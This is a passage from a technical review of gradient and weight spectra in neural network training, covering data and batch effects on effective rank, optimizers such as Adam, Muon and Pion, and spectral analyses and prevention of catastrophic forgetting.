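Lyle and colleagues found that TD learning on tasks with frequent rewards produced networks that generalised less between states than untrained networks or networks trained with policy gradients. They suggest that value functions often change abruptly from one state to the next, and that TD learning leads the network to fit these changes early. Training a new network to imitate the trained agent's policy improved generalisation.

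A value network can have a low feature rank and a high update rank at the same time, so this result is compatible with the rank collapse reported in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) found that rank collapses during Q-learning, a common form of TD learning, and attributed the collapse to training on the network's own predictions. They measured the rank of the features in the network's last hidden layer, with one row per state. Low-rank features limit how independently the output layer can adjust the values of different states, but updates to earlier layers can still separate those states.

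## How much of a measured spectrum comes from data, batch and optimizer?

Changing the training examples can alter the effective rank of a layer's gradient more than tenfold, even with the loss function held fixed. Batch size also affects the spectrum, and the optimizer changes it again before updating the weights. However, Sehanobish and Lovering, like Chen and colleagues, attribute differences in gradient spectra to the loss function.

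### One loss, different examples

Li and colleagues used the SFT loss throughout and varied the data. They scored the examples in a dataset, took the 200 with the highest scores and the 200 with the lowest, and computed gradients for the query, key, value and output matrices of each attention layer. They repeated this with four scores:

- **IFD** compares how well a model predicts the answer with and without the instruction.
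- **InsTag** counts the topic tags that GPT-4o gives the instruction.
- **Difficulty** is GPT-4o's rating of the instruction from 1 to 10.
- **Reward** is the grade that a model trained on human preferences gives the answer.

The table gives effective ranks, computed from the singular values themselves, for Qwen2.5-7B on the WizardLM dataset.

| Score | Key matrices, high / low group | Output matrices, high / low group |
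|---|---|---|
| IFD | 88.5 / 14.2 | 165.2 / 12.5 |
| InsTag | 95.6 / 19.9 | 180.5 / 22.3 |
| Difficulty | 91.5 / 18.5 | 167.8 / 20.7 |
| Reward | 91.5 / 35.6 | 166.8 / 41.4 |

The group with the higher score always had the higher effective rank. It also had the smaller nuclear norm (1.3 against 6.1 for the key matrices under IFD). The gap in effective rank depends on which model computes the scores. When GPT-2 computed the IFD scores instead of Qwen2.5-7B, the key matrices had effective ranks of 68.6 and 22.0. On Magpie, a cleaner dataset, the difficulty groups differed much less in effective rank (95.9 against 83.8), and their nuclear norms were the same.

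Li and colleagues compared reasoning data from s1.1, a set of hard mathematics problems, with data from GSM8K, whose problems are easier. The model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions to both. In the key matrices, the rank was 138.8 for s1.1 and 106.1 for GSM8K. In the output matrices, it was 509.9 for s1.1 and 263.1 for GSM8K.

The gap in rank between the two reasoning sets grew with model size, probably mostly because larger models have larger matrices. In the output matrices, the gap was 118 for the 1.5B model, 127 for the 3B model and 247 for the 7B model. These matrices have 1,536, 2,048 and 3,584 rows, so the gap is 6–8% of the maximum rank in all three. Li and colleagues instead take the growth as a sign that larger models distinguish data quality better. The spectra vary from layer to layer in quite different ways across model families, but s1.1 had the higher rank in Qwen, Llama and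 Gemma models.

### Does a higher rank mean richer learning?

Li and colleagues interpret a high effective rank as a richer update that probably helps a model generalise. They did not test whether choosing data by its spectrum produces a better model, and answer length is a simpler explanation for much of the gap. Each token position adds one outer product to the gradient, so an example with 20 tokens cannot give a gradient of rank above 20, whatever its quality. The study averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, which affects the gradient's size but not this limit. Answers to demanding instructions tend to be longer than answers to trivial ones, and the study does not control for length.

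The IFD figures are consistent with a shortage of tokens limiting the rank. In the low group, all four kinds of matrix have almost the same rank, between 12.5 and 14.2, as they would if too few tokens limited them all equally, regardless of size. In the high group, the ranks run from 88.5 to 165.2, and the larger matrices have higher ranks. This explanation holds only if Li and colleagues computed a spectrum for each example and then averaged, which they do not specify. If they pooled the 200 examples, each group probably had thousands of tokens, and the low ranks must come from errors that the examples have in common.

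*MI-Distillation* offers more direct evidence on length, with the opposite result. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the reasoning model QwQ-32B solved the same 500 competition problems, and their solutions averaged 516 and 3,133 tokens respectively. The long solutions gave smaller effective ranks in student models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the 7B model's value matrices, the rank was 11.1 with short solutions and 6.4 with long ones. Results for a 1.5B student were mixed.

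More tokens can lower the effective rank because they average out whatever the tokens do not have in common. Take the earlier example, with an average input of length 0.5, an average error of length 0.1 and deviations of typical length 1. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the common mode then has an energy share of about

$$\frac{n}{n + 400}.$$

That is 56% for 516 tokens and 89% for 3,133. A longer answer therefore has two opposite effects. It raises the maximum possible rank, which matters for very short answers, and strengthens any common component, which matters for long ones.

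Length does not fully explain the result in *MI-Distillation* either. The nuclear norm rose with the long solutions (from 1.12 to 1.76 in the 7B model's key matrices), and averaging over more tokens would not raise it. QwQ's solutions are full of phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check again". If a student rarely writes this way, many tokens will produce similar errors, which would make the gradient larger and concentrate it in fewer directions.

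The two papers interpret the same measure in opposite ways. *MI-Distillation* treats a low rank as a good sign, meaning that a capable student has turned a long solution into a coherent update. The training results support neither interpretation. Long solutions had a lower rank than short ones at both 3B and 7B, but they produced worse students at 3B and slightly better ones at 7B. At 1.5B, short solutions also produced the better students.

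The absolute numbers also differ widely. For key matrices in Qwen2.5-7B, *MI-Distillation* reports ranks of 8 to 10 on mathematical solutions, while Li and colleagues report 106 to 139 using the same formula. *MI-Distillation* averages over the spectra of single examples, so pooling by Li and colleagues could explain the difference.

### Sampling noise

A gradient made of pure noise has a very high effective rank but contains nothing the network can learn from, which is another reason not to equate rank with richness. Every batch gradient is the expected gradient (the average over all possible batches) plus noise that depends on which examples were drawn. Making the batch $N$ times larger shrinks this noise by a factor of about $\sqrt N$.

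Suppose the expected gradient of a 1,000 × 1,000 layer has a single mode with singular value 1, and a batch adds independent noise to every entry, with a Frobenius norm of 3. The largest singular value of the noise alone is only about 0.19, so the true mode stands out clearly, but the noise accounts for 90% of the batch gradient's squared Frobenius norm.

| Batch size | Norm of the noise | Stable rank | Effective rank, from the values |
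|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3 | 10 | 790 |
| 4× | 1.5 | 3.2 | 770 |
| 100× | 0.3 | 1.1 | 540 |

The correct value in every row is 1. Stable rank reaches 1 when the batch is large enough. Both data studies use effective rank computed from the singular values, which is still in the hundreds because the noise has a long tail.

Real noise is less evenly spread than this. It consists of the same outer products as the signal, so correlated inputs concentrate it too. In Chen and colleagues' control with random rewards, the reward is unrelated to the answer, so the expected policy gradient is zero and the measured spectrum is all noise, apart from any penalty terms.

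Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Spectra*, averaged gradients of Qwen3-0.6B over a batch of 1,024, computed the singular modes of the result, and measured how much small-batch gradients varied along each mode. The variance, divided by the squared singular value, rose steadily from the largest modes to the smallest. Some of this rise is automatic, because equal noise in every direction gives a larger ratio for modes with smaller singular values. The rise still means that a small batch gives a poor estimate of the small modes.

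Reinforcement learning adds noise of its own. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, define the signal-to-noise ratio of a layer's gradient as

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[G]\|_F^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|G - \mathbb{E}[G]\|_F^2}.$$

In the example above, the ratio is 1/9 for the smallest batch and 11 for the largest. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics and found a lower ratio for GRPO than for SFT throughout training. They attribute this mainly to GRPO having one reward for a whole answer, whereas SFT has a target for every token. They also point to GRPO's clipping and normalisation, which reweight or remove parts of the gradient.

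A low signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in the batch gradient, rather than the loss itself, may partly explain why successive GRPO steps are nearly perpendicular. For two independent batches at the same weights, the noise terms are unrelated, so only the expected gradient contributes to the inner product and the cosine is about $\mathrm{SNR}/(1+\mathrm{SNR})$. Sehanobish and Lovering's cosine of 0.04 for GRPO on MATH would follow from a ratio of 0.04, even if the expected gradient never changed direction. With a batch 100 times larger, the ratio would be 4 and the cosine 0.8.

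### From the gradient to the applied update

Only plain gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient. Adam keeps a running average $M$ of recent gradients and a running average $V$ of their squared entries, and changes the weights by $-\eta M/(\sqrt V + \epsilon)$, entry by entry. On the first step this is close to $-\eta$ times the sign of each entry, and taking signs can greatly change the spectrum. For example, the 100 × 100 matrix with entries $i - j$ has rank 2, but the matrix of its signs has rank 100, with 82% of the energy in its top two modes. Taking signs can also lower the rank. If every entry of the gradient is positive, the matrix of signs is all ones and has rank 1, whatever the gradient's rank.

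Muon works on singular values instead of entries. It divides its running average of gradients by the Frobenius norm and then, typically five times, replaces the result $X$ with

$$aX + bXX^{\top}X + cX(X^{\top}X)^2,$$

where $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$. The singular directions stay the same, and each singular value $\sigma$ becomes $a\sigma + b\sigma^3 + c\sigma^5$. After five rounds, a singular value of 0.9 has become 0.68, one of 0.01 has become 0.70, and one of 0.001 has become 0.47. A ratio of 90 to 1 has disappeared.

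Under Muon, two losses with very different gradient spectra therefore produce updates with nearly the same flat spectrum, though the directions of those updates can still differ.

*Orthogonal Witness Control for Muon Optimization via Sigmoid Spectral Reshaping* (2026) introduces Soren, an optimizer meant as a compromise between Muon and gradient descent. It replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$, so larger modes keep some advantage. But the function is 1/2 at zero, so the strongest mode gets at most twice the weight of the weakest active one, which makes Soren much closer to Muon than to gradient descent. In pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model, Soren reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.29, against 18.41 for Muon and 20.82 for AdamW.

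### When flattening helps

Davis and Drusvyatskiy derive their condition for preferring a flat step from two ways of limiting the curvature term $\|UA\|_F^2$, where $U$ is the update and $A$ holds the activations entering the layer:

$$\|UA\|_F^2 \le \|A\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2\,\|U\|_F^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|UA\|_F^2 \le \|A\|_F^2\,\|U\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2 .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the largest singular value. The best step under the first limit is gradient descent, and the best step under the second is a "flat" step, whose singular values are all equal. The ratio of the flat step's guaranteed improvement to gradient descent's is the gradient's nuclear rank divided by the activations' stable rank. If these ranks are 100 and 4, the flat step's guaranteed improvement is 25 times larger.

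Such numbers are realistic. Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that, under idealised assumptions, the stable rank of activations stays below a small constant, regardless of network width. In a small GPT-style model, the activations inside the feedforward blocks stayed far below their maximum rank of 3,072 throughout training, while the gradients kept large nuclear ranks.

However, the derivation assumes an exact gradient, and noise raises the nuclear rank just as it raises the other counts. In the example with one true mode and noise of norm 3, the nuclear rank of the measured gradient is about 665, which easily meets the condition. Flattening that gradient would be a mistake because it would reduce the true mode's share of the update's energy from 10% to 0.1%.

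### Muon's failure in reinforcement learning

Fan and colleagues found this kind of failure in RLVR. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on MATH and GSM8K, using GRPO and a variant called GMPO. In all eight combinations of model, dataset and algorithm, AdamW improved accuracy, while accuracy under Muon stayed near zero, often below its starting value.

Their remedy, Pion, keeps Muon's procedure but changes the coefficients. A few rounds raise all the singular values, and the remaining rounds push large ones towards 1 and small ones towards 0. With two rounds of the first kind and three of the second, the cutoff is about 0.3 of the matrix's norm, so at most about a dozen modes can pass. Pion trained successfully in all eight settings and did better than AdamW. This agrees with the success of Chen and colleagues' optimizer Ares, which also discards small modes. However,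 Pion did worse than AdamW when it didn't treat each attention head as a separate matrix.

Whether amplified noise explains Muon's collapse is less certain. Removing modes also shortens the step, because every mode that Pion keeps adds the same energy, so a fair comparison would need a lower learning rate for Muon. Fan and colleagues also built a reversed version of Pion that shrinks large modes and amplifies small ones. It learned nothing, as expected if the small modes are noise. But if amplified noise were enough to cause a collapse, accuracy should have collapsed here too, and it stayed at its starting level.

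In robot control, the gradient's low rank comes from the task. Fan and colleagues trained models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, each described by only seven numbers. The part of the network that outputs movements had a lower effective rank than the parts that process images and language. A real robot succeeded in 85.6% of trials with models trained using the Pion optimizer, compared with 38.9% for Muon and 31.1% for AdamW.

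### Does a shared spike slow the learning of rare content?

Fan and colleagues treat the largest modes as the useful part of the gradient. Huang and colleagues argue nearly the reverse for pretraining. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, they found that the top 1.5% or so of modes formed a "spike", with singular values one to two orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They claim the spike carries common grammar and that its dominance slows the learning of rarer content in the tail.

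Two interventions support the link to common language. Dividing each token's loss by the token's frequency reduced the largest singular value by more than 25%. Shuffling the words within sentences raised the leading singular values by up to 75%, presumably because training was correcting for the missing word order. The tail barely changed in either case.

They propose two ways in which the spike could hold back the tail. The first involves the learning rate. For steps of plain gradient descent, the rate that lowers the loss most on average is, to second order,

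$$\eta^* = \frac{\|\bar g\|^2}{\bar g^{\top} H \bar g + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma H)/B},$$

where $\bar g$ is the expected gradient as a vector, $H$ the Hessian, $\Sigma$ the covariance of one example's gradient and $B$ the batch size. Noise along steep directions increases the denominator. If most of the noise is in the spike, it limits the learning rate for every direction, including quiet ones that could take longer steps.

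The second involves Adam's divisor. In Qwen3-0.6B the spike held about 50% of the energy of $M$ but 97% of the energy of $V$. Huang and colleagues conclude that the spike sets the divisor and shrinks tail updates by about two orders of magnitude. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the entries of $V$ are averages of squares, so they are all positive and have a large common mode whatever the gradient is like. For pure noise of equal variance, $V$ is nearly constant and has almost all its energy in one mode, even though the gradient has no spike. Their estimate of the shrinkage compares Adam's update with one that divides by what is left of $V$ after removing the top modes, and that remainder is small partly because the common mode has been removed too.

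The optimizer Spectra provides a better test because it reduces the spike's singular values to the typical size of those in the tail and leaves the tail unchanged. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 50 billion tokens, it reached the same loss 30% faster than AdamW and finished with a lower loss than Muon. This suggests that the spike slows pretraining, but faster training overall is only indirect evidence about rare content.

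The stage of training may explain the disagreement over large modes. In pretraining, batches are huge and the tail has a lot of signal, as Thomas found in Pythia. In RLVR the signal is weak, and the small modes may contain little but noise.

### Forgetting under Muon

Muon would be expected to cause more forgetting than AdamW if narrow updates were safer, but the opposite prediction is also possible. *When Muon Meets Task Interference* (2026) derives a limit on forgetting from the bounded singular values of Muon's updates. A step with learning rate $\eta$ can change a layer's output by at most about $\eta$ times the length of the input. The bound protects against the worst case, where an old task's inputs lie along the update's main direction. It gives no advantage for randomly oriented inputs, because narrow and flat updates of equal norm then do the same damage on average.

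Experimental results have been mixed. In *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods*, Sincari, Gheorghe and Barbalau (2026) trained the language model T5-Large on four text classification tasks in sequence, using a rank-8 LoRA adapter for each. The stable rank of each step's change to the weights was about 1.4 with AdamW and 7.0 with Muon, and the steps were of similar size. Accuracy just after learning each task was 83% with both optimizers, but by the end of the sequence, accuracy on the earlier tasks had dropped by 9.7 points with AdamW and 2.7 with Muon.

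Muon did not reduce forgetting on TRACE, a sequence of eight more varied tasks including code and several languages. Forgetting was below one point with either optimizer. Muon still had the higher final accuracy because it learned each task better.

Results differ for full fine-tuning. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2 Small once with AdamW and once with Muon, then fine-tuned both models with each optimizer on mathematics, instructions or code. They tried many learning rates and compared the loss on pretraining text at equal performance on the new task. Fine-tuning with the same optimizer as in pretraining always gave the better trade-off between the two. AdamW also did better than Muon on Llama-2-7B, which had been pretrained with AdamW.

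Their explanation is that each optimizer leaves the network with a different loss landscape, and an update does less damage when its structure suits the curvature around the weights. AdamW produced sparser activations than Muon, and weight matrices with a lower average stable rank (66 against 115). *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports a compatible result for models pretrained with AdamW. Pythia-70M had an average loss on pretraining text of 3.81 after fine-tuning with AdamW, and about 4.10 after fine-tuning with Muon-based methods.

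These results do not necessarily conflict with the T5 experiment, which measured forgetting of tasks learned during fine-tuning. Each of its runs used the same optimizer for the old and new tasks, so neither optimizer had the advantage of a better match. The experiments show that neither flat nor narrow updates are always safer, because the effect of an update's shape depends on how the network acquired the knowledge at risk.

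### A fair comparison of two losses

A comparison can attribute a difference in spectra to the loss only if it holds the other influences fixed. The following procedure does this for a pair of losses such as SFT and GRPO:

1. **Use the same weights and layers.** Compute both gradients at one frozen checkpoint, for the same matrices, and repeat at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint.
2. **Use the same inputs.** Sample a set of answers once and apply both losses to it, for example with SFT weights and then with GRPO advantages. The layer inputs are then identical, and only the errors differ. A second comparison, with each loss on its usual text, shows how much the text adds.
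3. **Match the token count.** Give both losses the same number of token positions with nonzero weight. In GRPO, leave out groups in which every answer got the same reward.
4. **Measure the noise.** Split the batch into halves with gradients $G_1$ and $G_2$, keeping all the answers to a prompt in the same half. The expected gradient cancels in $(G_1 - G_2)/2$, which otherwise has the same noise level as the full-batch gradient $(G_1 + G_2)/2$. Modes that are no larger in the second matrix than in the first are not evidence of signal. Repeat with a larger batch to see whether the rank is still falling.
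5. **Report more than one measure.** Give the stable rank as well as an effective rank, state whether the latter uses the singular values or their squares, and say whether the spectra come from single examples or a pooled batch.
6. **Measure the update too.** With the weights still frozen, run the optimizer on enough batches to fill its running averages, and then compute the spectrum of the step it would take. For interference, this is the matrix that matters.

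## Does new learning fall on the directions that earlier tasks use?

Two randomly oriented gradients in a wide layer barely affect each other, so serious forgetting requires later tasks to change the directions that earlier tasks depend on. In *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026) looked for this overlap in the weights. They trained networks on one task after another, identified the singular modes of each weight matrix that seemed to hold what the network had learned, and checked whether the next task changed the same modes.

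### Telling learned modes from random ones

A network starts training with random weights, and large random matrices have predictable spectra. Suppose the entries of an $m \times n$ matrix are independent, with mean zero and variance $s/\max(m,n)$. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result from random matrix theory, the singular values then fill a band from

$$\sqrt{s}\,(1-\sqrt{\gamma}) \quad\text{to}\quad \sqrt{s}\,(1+\sqrt{\gamma}), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\min(m,n)}{\max(m,n)}.$$

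For example, a 3,072 × 768 feedforward matrix in GPT-2 Small has $\gamma = 1/4$, so its band runs from $0.5\sqrt s$ to $1.5\sqrt s$. In a square matrix the band starts at zero.

Training pushes some singular values out of the band. Kallel and colleagues call the modes outside it the "spectral edge" and the modes inside it the "bulk". The upper edge lies above the band and the lower edge below it. They locate the band in a trained matrix by estimating $s$ from the median squared singular value, which a few outliers hardly affect. Before training, fewer than 0.2% of modes fell outside the fitted band, so the method rarely misclassifies random modes as learned.

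The cutoff can miss learned modes. In a large square random matrix with $s = 1$, the band ends at 2, and an added rank-one signal produces an outlier only if its own singular value exceeds 1. Training also makes the entries dependent on one another, which the law doesn't account for. The cutoff is therefore a reasonable convention but not a strict test of what the network has learned.

### Three sequences of tasks

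The main experiments used three networks, each trained from scratch on four tasks in a row, with five random seeds.

| Network | Tasks, in order | Output layer | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | Four robot-arm skills, learned from demonstrations | One per task | SGD |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | Four sets of 25 classes from the photograph collection CIFAR-100 | One per task | SGD with momentum |
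| GPT-2 Small | English, mathematical text, computer code, German | Shared | AdamW |

Kallel and colleagues did not reuse data from earlier tasks when they trained the networks on later ones. From the second task onwards, they froze the input layers, most biases and GPT-2's output matrix, so that forgetting had to come from the matrices they were analysing. Only the hidden weight matrices and the task-specific output layers could still change.

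They report losses as a percentage of the "learning gain", which is how much a task's loss fell while the network trained on it. Forgetting of 50% means that later training undid half of that fall.

### Undoing part of the change

Let $\Delta W$ be the change in a weight matrix over one task, and let $P_U$ and $P_V$ be the projections onto the output and input directions of the edge modes. The product $(I-P_U)\,\Delta W\,(I-P_V)$ is the part of the change that avoids the edge on both sides. The rest,

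$$\Delta W - (I-P_U)\,\Delta W\,(I-P_V),$$

has an edge direction as its input, its output or both. Kallel and colleagues subtracted this edge-involving part from the trained weights and measured the loss on every task learned so far. As a control, they picked the same number of bulk modes at random and subtracted the part of the change that involved those.

Removing the edge-involving part damaged the newest task more than the control did at every stage of every network, and at least ten times more for the first task. It also partly restored older tasks, lowering their loss in 16 of 18 comparisons, while the control restored them much less. Both exceptions were GPT-2's first task, English text.

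The damage to the newest task is not very surprising, because the edge in this test is computed from the weights at the end of the stage and so includes any modes the stage has just built. For the first task, which starts from random weights, the edge consists almost entirely of such modes, so removing them should be destructive. The recovery of older tasks is better evidence, because the choice of directions does not guarantee it.

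Removing the edge-involving part could have a greater effect because that part is larger. To check, Kallel and colleagues rescaled the two parts to equal energy in each matrix. Edge removal still did more damage to the newest task in 11 of 12 stages, and it lowered the loss on older tasks in 17 of 18 comparisons. The effect therefore depends on the location of the change as well as its size.

### Stable directions, altered connections

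Later tasks keep most of the existing edge modes and add more. Kallel and colleagues measured how much of the space spanned by the upper-edge directions was still in the upper edge after the next task. In one example layer from each network, the score was between 0.77 and 0.89, where 1 means complete preservation and chance would give at most 0.20. After all four tasks, 97% of the edge modes from the first task were still in the edge in ResNet-18 and the small network, and 81% in GPT-2. Between the end of the first task and the end of the last, the number of edge modes rose 2.3-fold in ResNet-18 and roughly 1.7-fold in the other two networks.

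The lower edge was less durable. Its scores in the example layers were between 0.31 and 0.48, still well above chance (less than 0.015). Kallel and colleagues suggest that it holds structure useful for the current task but harder to reuse.

A network can keep its edge directions and still forget, because a task depends on how the layer maps input directions to output directions. Suppose a layer has two edge modes and maps input direction $v_1$ to $5u_1$ and $v_2$ to $3u_2$. If a new task adds $4u_2v_1^{\top}$ to the weights, the layer still uses the same input and output directions. But it now maps $v_1$ to $5u_1 + 4u_2$, which is wrong for the old task.

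Pretrained models have similarly stable directions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, found that fine-tuning barely rotates the leading singular vectors of vision and language models. Swapping the top 30 singular vectors between copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on different tasks reduced performance little, whereas replacing them with random vectors clearly damaged it.

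Yu and colleagues say the leading singular vectors stay stable mainly because fine-tuning changes are small compared with the pretrained weights. In some layers, however, the largest singular value of the change was as large as that of the weights, and the leading vectors stayed stable there because the change pointed along them. Fine-tuning on random labels rotated the vectors substantially, so stability seems to require a new task that can use what the model has already learned.

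### Where the next task's changes land

Kallel and colleagues examined where new learning falls by expressing each change in terms of the singular directions that existed before the task began. The new task did not shape these directions, so this method avoids the problem with the removal test.

In one convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the entries that involve an upper-edge input or output direction make up 11% of the matrix but received 39% of the energy of the change during the second task, about five times as much per entry as the rest of the matrix. The concentration was strongest in entries where both directions belonged to the upper edge. Averaged over all the hidden matrices of a network, these entries received 11 to 127 times the mean energy per entry, depending on the network and the task.

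Still, 61% of the energy in the ResNet-18 layer fell outside the upper edge. In addition, 78% of the layer's entries involve input directions that the existing weights map to zero, and most of these entries changed little. The contrast is therefore partly between directions that the layer uses and directions that it maps to zero. It would probably be smaller in a comparison with the bulk alone.

The gradient explains why the change concentrates in the edge. Each example contributes the outer product of its backpropagated error $\delta$ and the layer's input $h$. For an existing pair of directions, $v_l$ on the input side and $u_k$ on the output side, the matching entry of this product is

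$$(u_k\cdot\delta)\,(v_l\cdot h),$$

which is large only if the input has a large component along $v_l$ and the error has one along $u_k$.

Kallel and colleagues measured both factors, the inputs and the errors, on the second task's data before training on it. In the example layers, the inputs projected 6.3 to 7.3 times more strongly onto the upper edge than onto the bulk (as mean squared components), and the errors 2.4 to 4.3 times. Across all networks and tasks, the inputs and the errors each projected more strongly onto the upper edge in at least 90% of the hidden matrices. The inputs do so because they come from lower layers that earlier tasks trained. The errors also pass back through trained layers, but they start from the new task's targets, which may be why the difference is smaller for them.

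Large projections do not guarantee a large gradient, because contributions from different examples can cancel. Kallel and colleagues therefore also computed the gradient of the new task's loss, again before any training. In the layers they inspected, the entries involving the upper edge had 2.2 to 8.9 times the average energy, so the overlap is present from the first step.

Some of the overlap may have little to do with the particular tasks. The measurement doesn't subtract the average input, and the inputs to a hidden layer often have a large common component. Almost any data would project strongly onto an edge mode whose input direction lies near this average. The overlap would still cause forgetting, but it would appear even between unrelated tasks. Repeating the measurement with centred inputs would show how much of the factor of 6 or 7 remains.

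### Protecting the edge

If changes to the edge cause forgetting, blocking them should reduce it. Before each new task, Kallel and colleagues added the current edge directions to a protected set and replaced every update $\Delta W$ with $(I-P_U)\,\Delta W\,(I-P_V)$, where $P_U$ and $P_V$ now project onto the whole protected set. They applied this to the gradient and again to the optimizer's step, because momentum and Adam's rescaling can reintroduce the components removed from the gradient. As a control, they instead protected an equal number of randomly chosen bulk modes.

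In ResNet-18, ordinary training undid 54% of the learning gain on the first three tasks. Protecting bulk modes reduced this to 51%, while protecting the edge reduced it to 28%. The network still learned the new tasks almost as well, with a final loss higher by 0.5% of the learning gain.

The benefit was smaller elsewhere. In GPT-2, forgetting fell from 65% to 59% with edge protection, and was 66% with bulk protection. In the small robot-control network, edge protection cut forgetting by about a third, but only to 102%, so the average loss on the old tasks ended higher than before the network had learned them. Evidently, changes outside the protected directions can also do serious damage. They alter each layer's output, so later layers receive inputs they did not learn to handle.

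A fourth experiment fine-tuned the public pretrained GPT-2 on four text classification tasks. The loss on WebText, the kind of text used in pretraining, rose by 0.31 nats per token with ordinary fine-tuning and by 0.24 with edge protection. Bulk protection made the rise about a tenth larger, perhaps because it diverted more of the change into the edge. However, edge protection did not reduce forgetting of the earlier classification tasks, possibly because brief fine-tuning makes changes too weak to produce new modes outside the band, so the method does not detect or protect them.

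These experiments support protecting edge modes rather than random bulk modes, but they do not test the random-matrix cutoff itself. The upper edge is the set of modes with the largest singular values, and in the three networks trained from scratch, protecting it alone worked about as well as protecting both edges. So a rule such as "protect the top 10% of modes" might work equally well.

Protecting other kinds of leading directions can fail. *Does Catastrophic Forgetting Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Schlegel, 2026) describes a small student project that blocked updates along the ten directions in which the loss curved most steeply. The network learned to classify MNIST digits under ten different pixel scramblings, one after another. Forgetting was 33.5 percentage points with the block and 31.3 without it. Schlegel defines the blocked directions by the current training loss, so they are the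 ones that matter to the new task, which may not be the ones that matter to the old tasks.

### Gradient projection memory

Steering updates away from directions that earlier tasks use predates work on the spectral edge. In 2018, orthogonal weight modification kept updates perpendicular to the inputs of past tasks, and in 2020, orthogonal gradient descent kept them perpendicular to stored gradients. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) introduced a more efficient method based on inputs.

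After each task, the method passes a few hundred examples or fewer through the network and collects the inputs that reach each layer. A singular value decomposition of these inputs gives their main directions, and the method stores enough of them to cover a set share of the energy, usually between 95% and nearly 100%. If the columns of $M$ are the stored directions, every later gradient $G$ becomes

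$$G - G M M^{\top}.$$

With plain gradient descent, the total change in the weights then satisfies $\Delta W h = 0$ for any old input $h$ made up of stored directions, so the layer's response to that input does not change. If this holds in every layer, the network's predictions also stay the same.

Gradient projection memory protects the directions that inputs from earlier tasks occupied, so it needs a sample of each task's data when the task ends. Edge protection computes its directions from the weights alone. It also blocks changes on the output side, which gradient projection memory allows. For a single linear layer, protecting the input directions is enough.

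Saha and colleagues trained a network on ten tasks one after another, each a set of CIFAR-100 classes with its own output layer. The network averaged 72.5% accuracy with essentially no forgetting, while a network trained on all the tasks together averaged 79.6%.

The method's weakness is that its memory fills up. After five dissimilar image datasets, the method had blocked 78% of the available directions. In a ten-task experiment with scrambled digits, the memory contained all 100 input directions of one hidden layer after the sixth task, so that layer could no longer change.

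Later methods try to restrict new learning less. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) allows reduced updates along the stored directions, with the reduction depending on each direction's importance, as estimated from the singular values. In *Provable Forgetting Bounds Drive Capacity Savings*, Barinka, Lanzillotta and colleagues apply a similar idea to LoRA adapters. They keep only the directions of a task's activations whose singular values exceed a common threshold, so the rank can vary by task and layer.

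### Predicting forgetting before training

The methods above protect directions in the weights. In *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) instead derive a formula for how training on task B will change the network's predictions on task A. The formula uses only quantities available before the first step on B.

Let $\theta_A$ be the weights after task A, flattened into one vector, and let $d$ be the change that training on B will make. The matrices $J_A$ and $J_B$ contain the derivatives of the network's outputs on the two tasks' examples with respect to the weights, calculated at $\theta_A$. Let $r_B$ be the current error on B, meaning the predictions minus the targets. If the outputs are approximately linear in the weights, the error after training is $r_B + J_B d$, and training minimises

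$$\tfrac12\|r_B + J_B d\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|d\|^2,$$

where the second term is an optional penalty for moving away from $\theta_A$. Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives

$$(J_B^{\top}J_B + \lambda I)\,d = -J_B^{\top} r_B .$$

This system has one equation for each weight, which may mean millions. But $(J_B^{\top}J_B + \lambda I)J_B^{\top}$ equals $J_B^{\top}(J_BJ_B^{\top} + \lambda I)$, so the solution is also

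$$d = -J_B^{\top}(K_{BB}+\lambda I)^{-1} r_B, \qquad K_{BB} = J_BJ_B^{\top}.$$

The matrix to invert now has one row for each output on each of B's examples. Multiplying $d$ by $J_A$ gives the change in the old predictions:

$$\Delta f_A = -K_{AB}\,(K_{BB}+\lambda I)^{-1}\, r_B, \qquad K_{AB} = J_AJ_B^{\top}.$$

Without the penalty, the inverse becomes a pseudoinverse, and the formula describes gradient descent that starts at $\theta_A$ and fits B exactly.

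Each entry of the kernel matrix $K_{AB}$ is the inner product of an old example's output gradient and a new example's output gradient. If every entry is zero, training on the new task does not change the old predictions. If each task has one example, and the two output gradients have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 between them, correcting an error of 1 on the new example shifts the old prediction by 0.2.

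Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020) had already derived a closely related expression in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*. They used it to put an upper bound on the total change in predictions, based on the angles between the two tasks' gradient subspaces. Smaller angles allow more forgetting. Hidekel and Raviv use theirs to find which predictions will change.

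### Why so few modes carry the forgetting

The eigenvectors of $K_{AA} = J_AJ_A^{\top}$ are patterns of change across the old task's predictions. Let $\sigma_i$ be the $i$-th singular value of $J_A$ and $v_i$ the matching direction in weight space. The change in the $i$-th pattern is then

$$c_i = \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot d).$$

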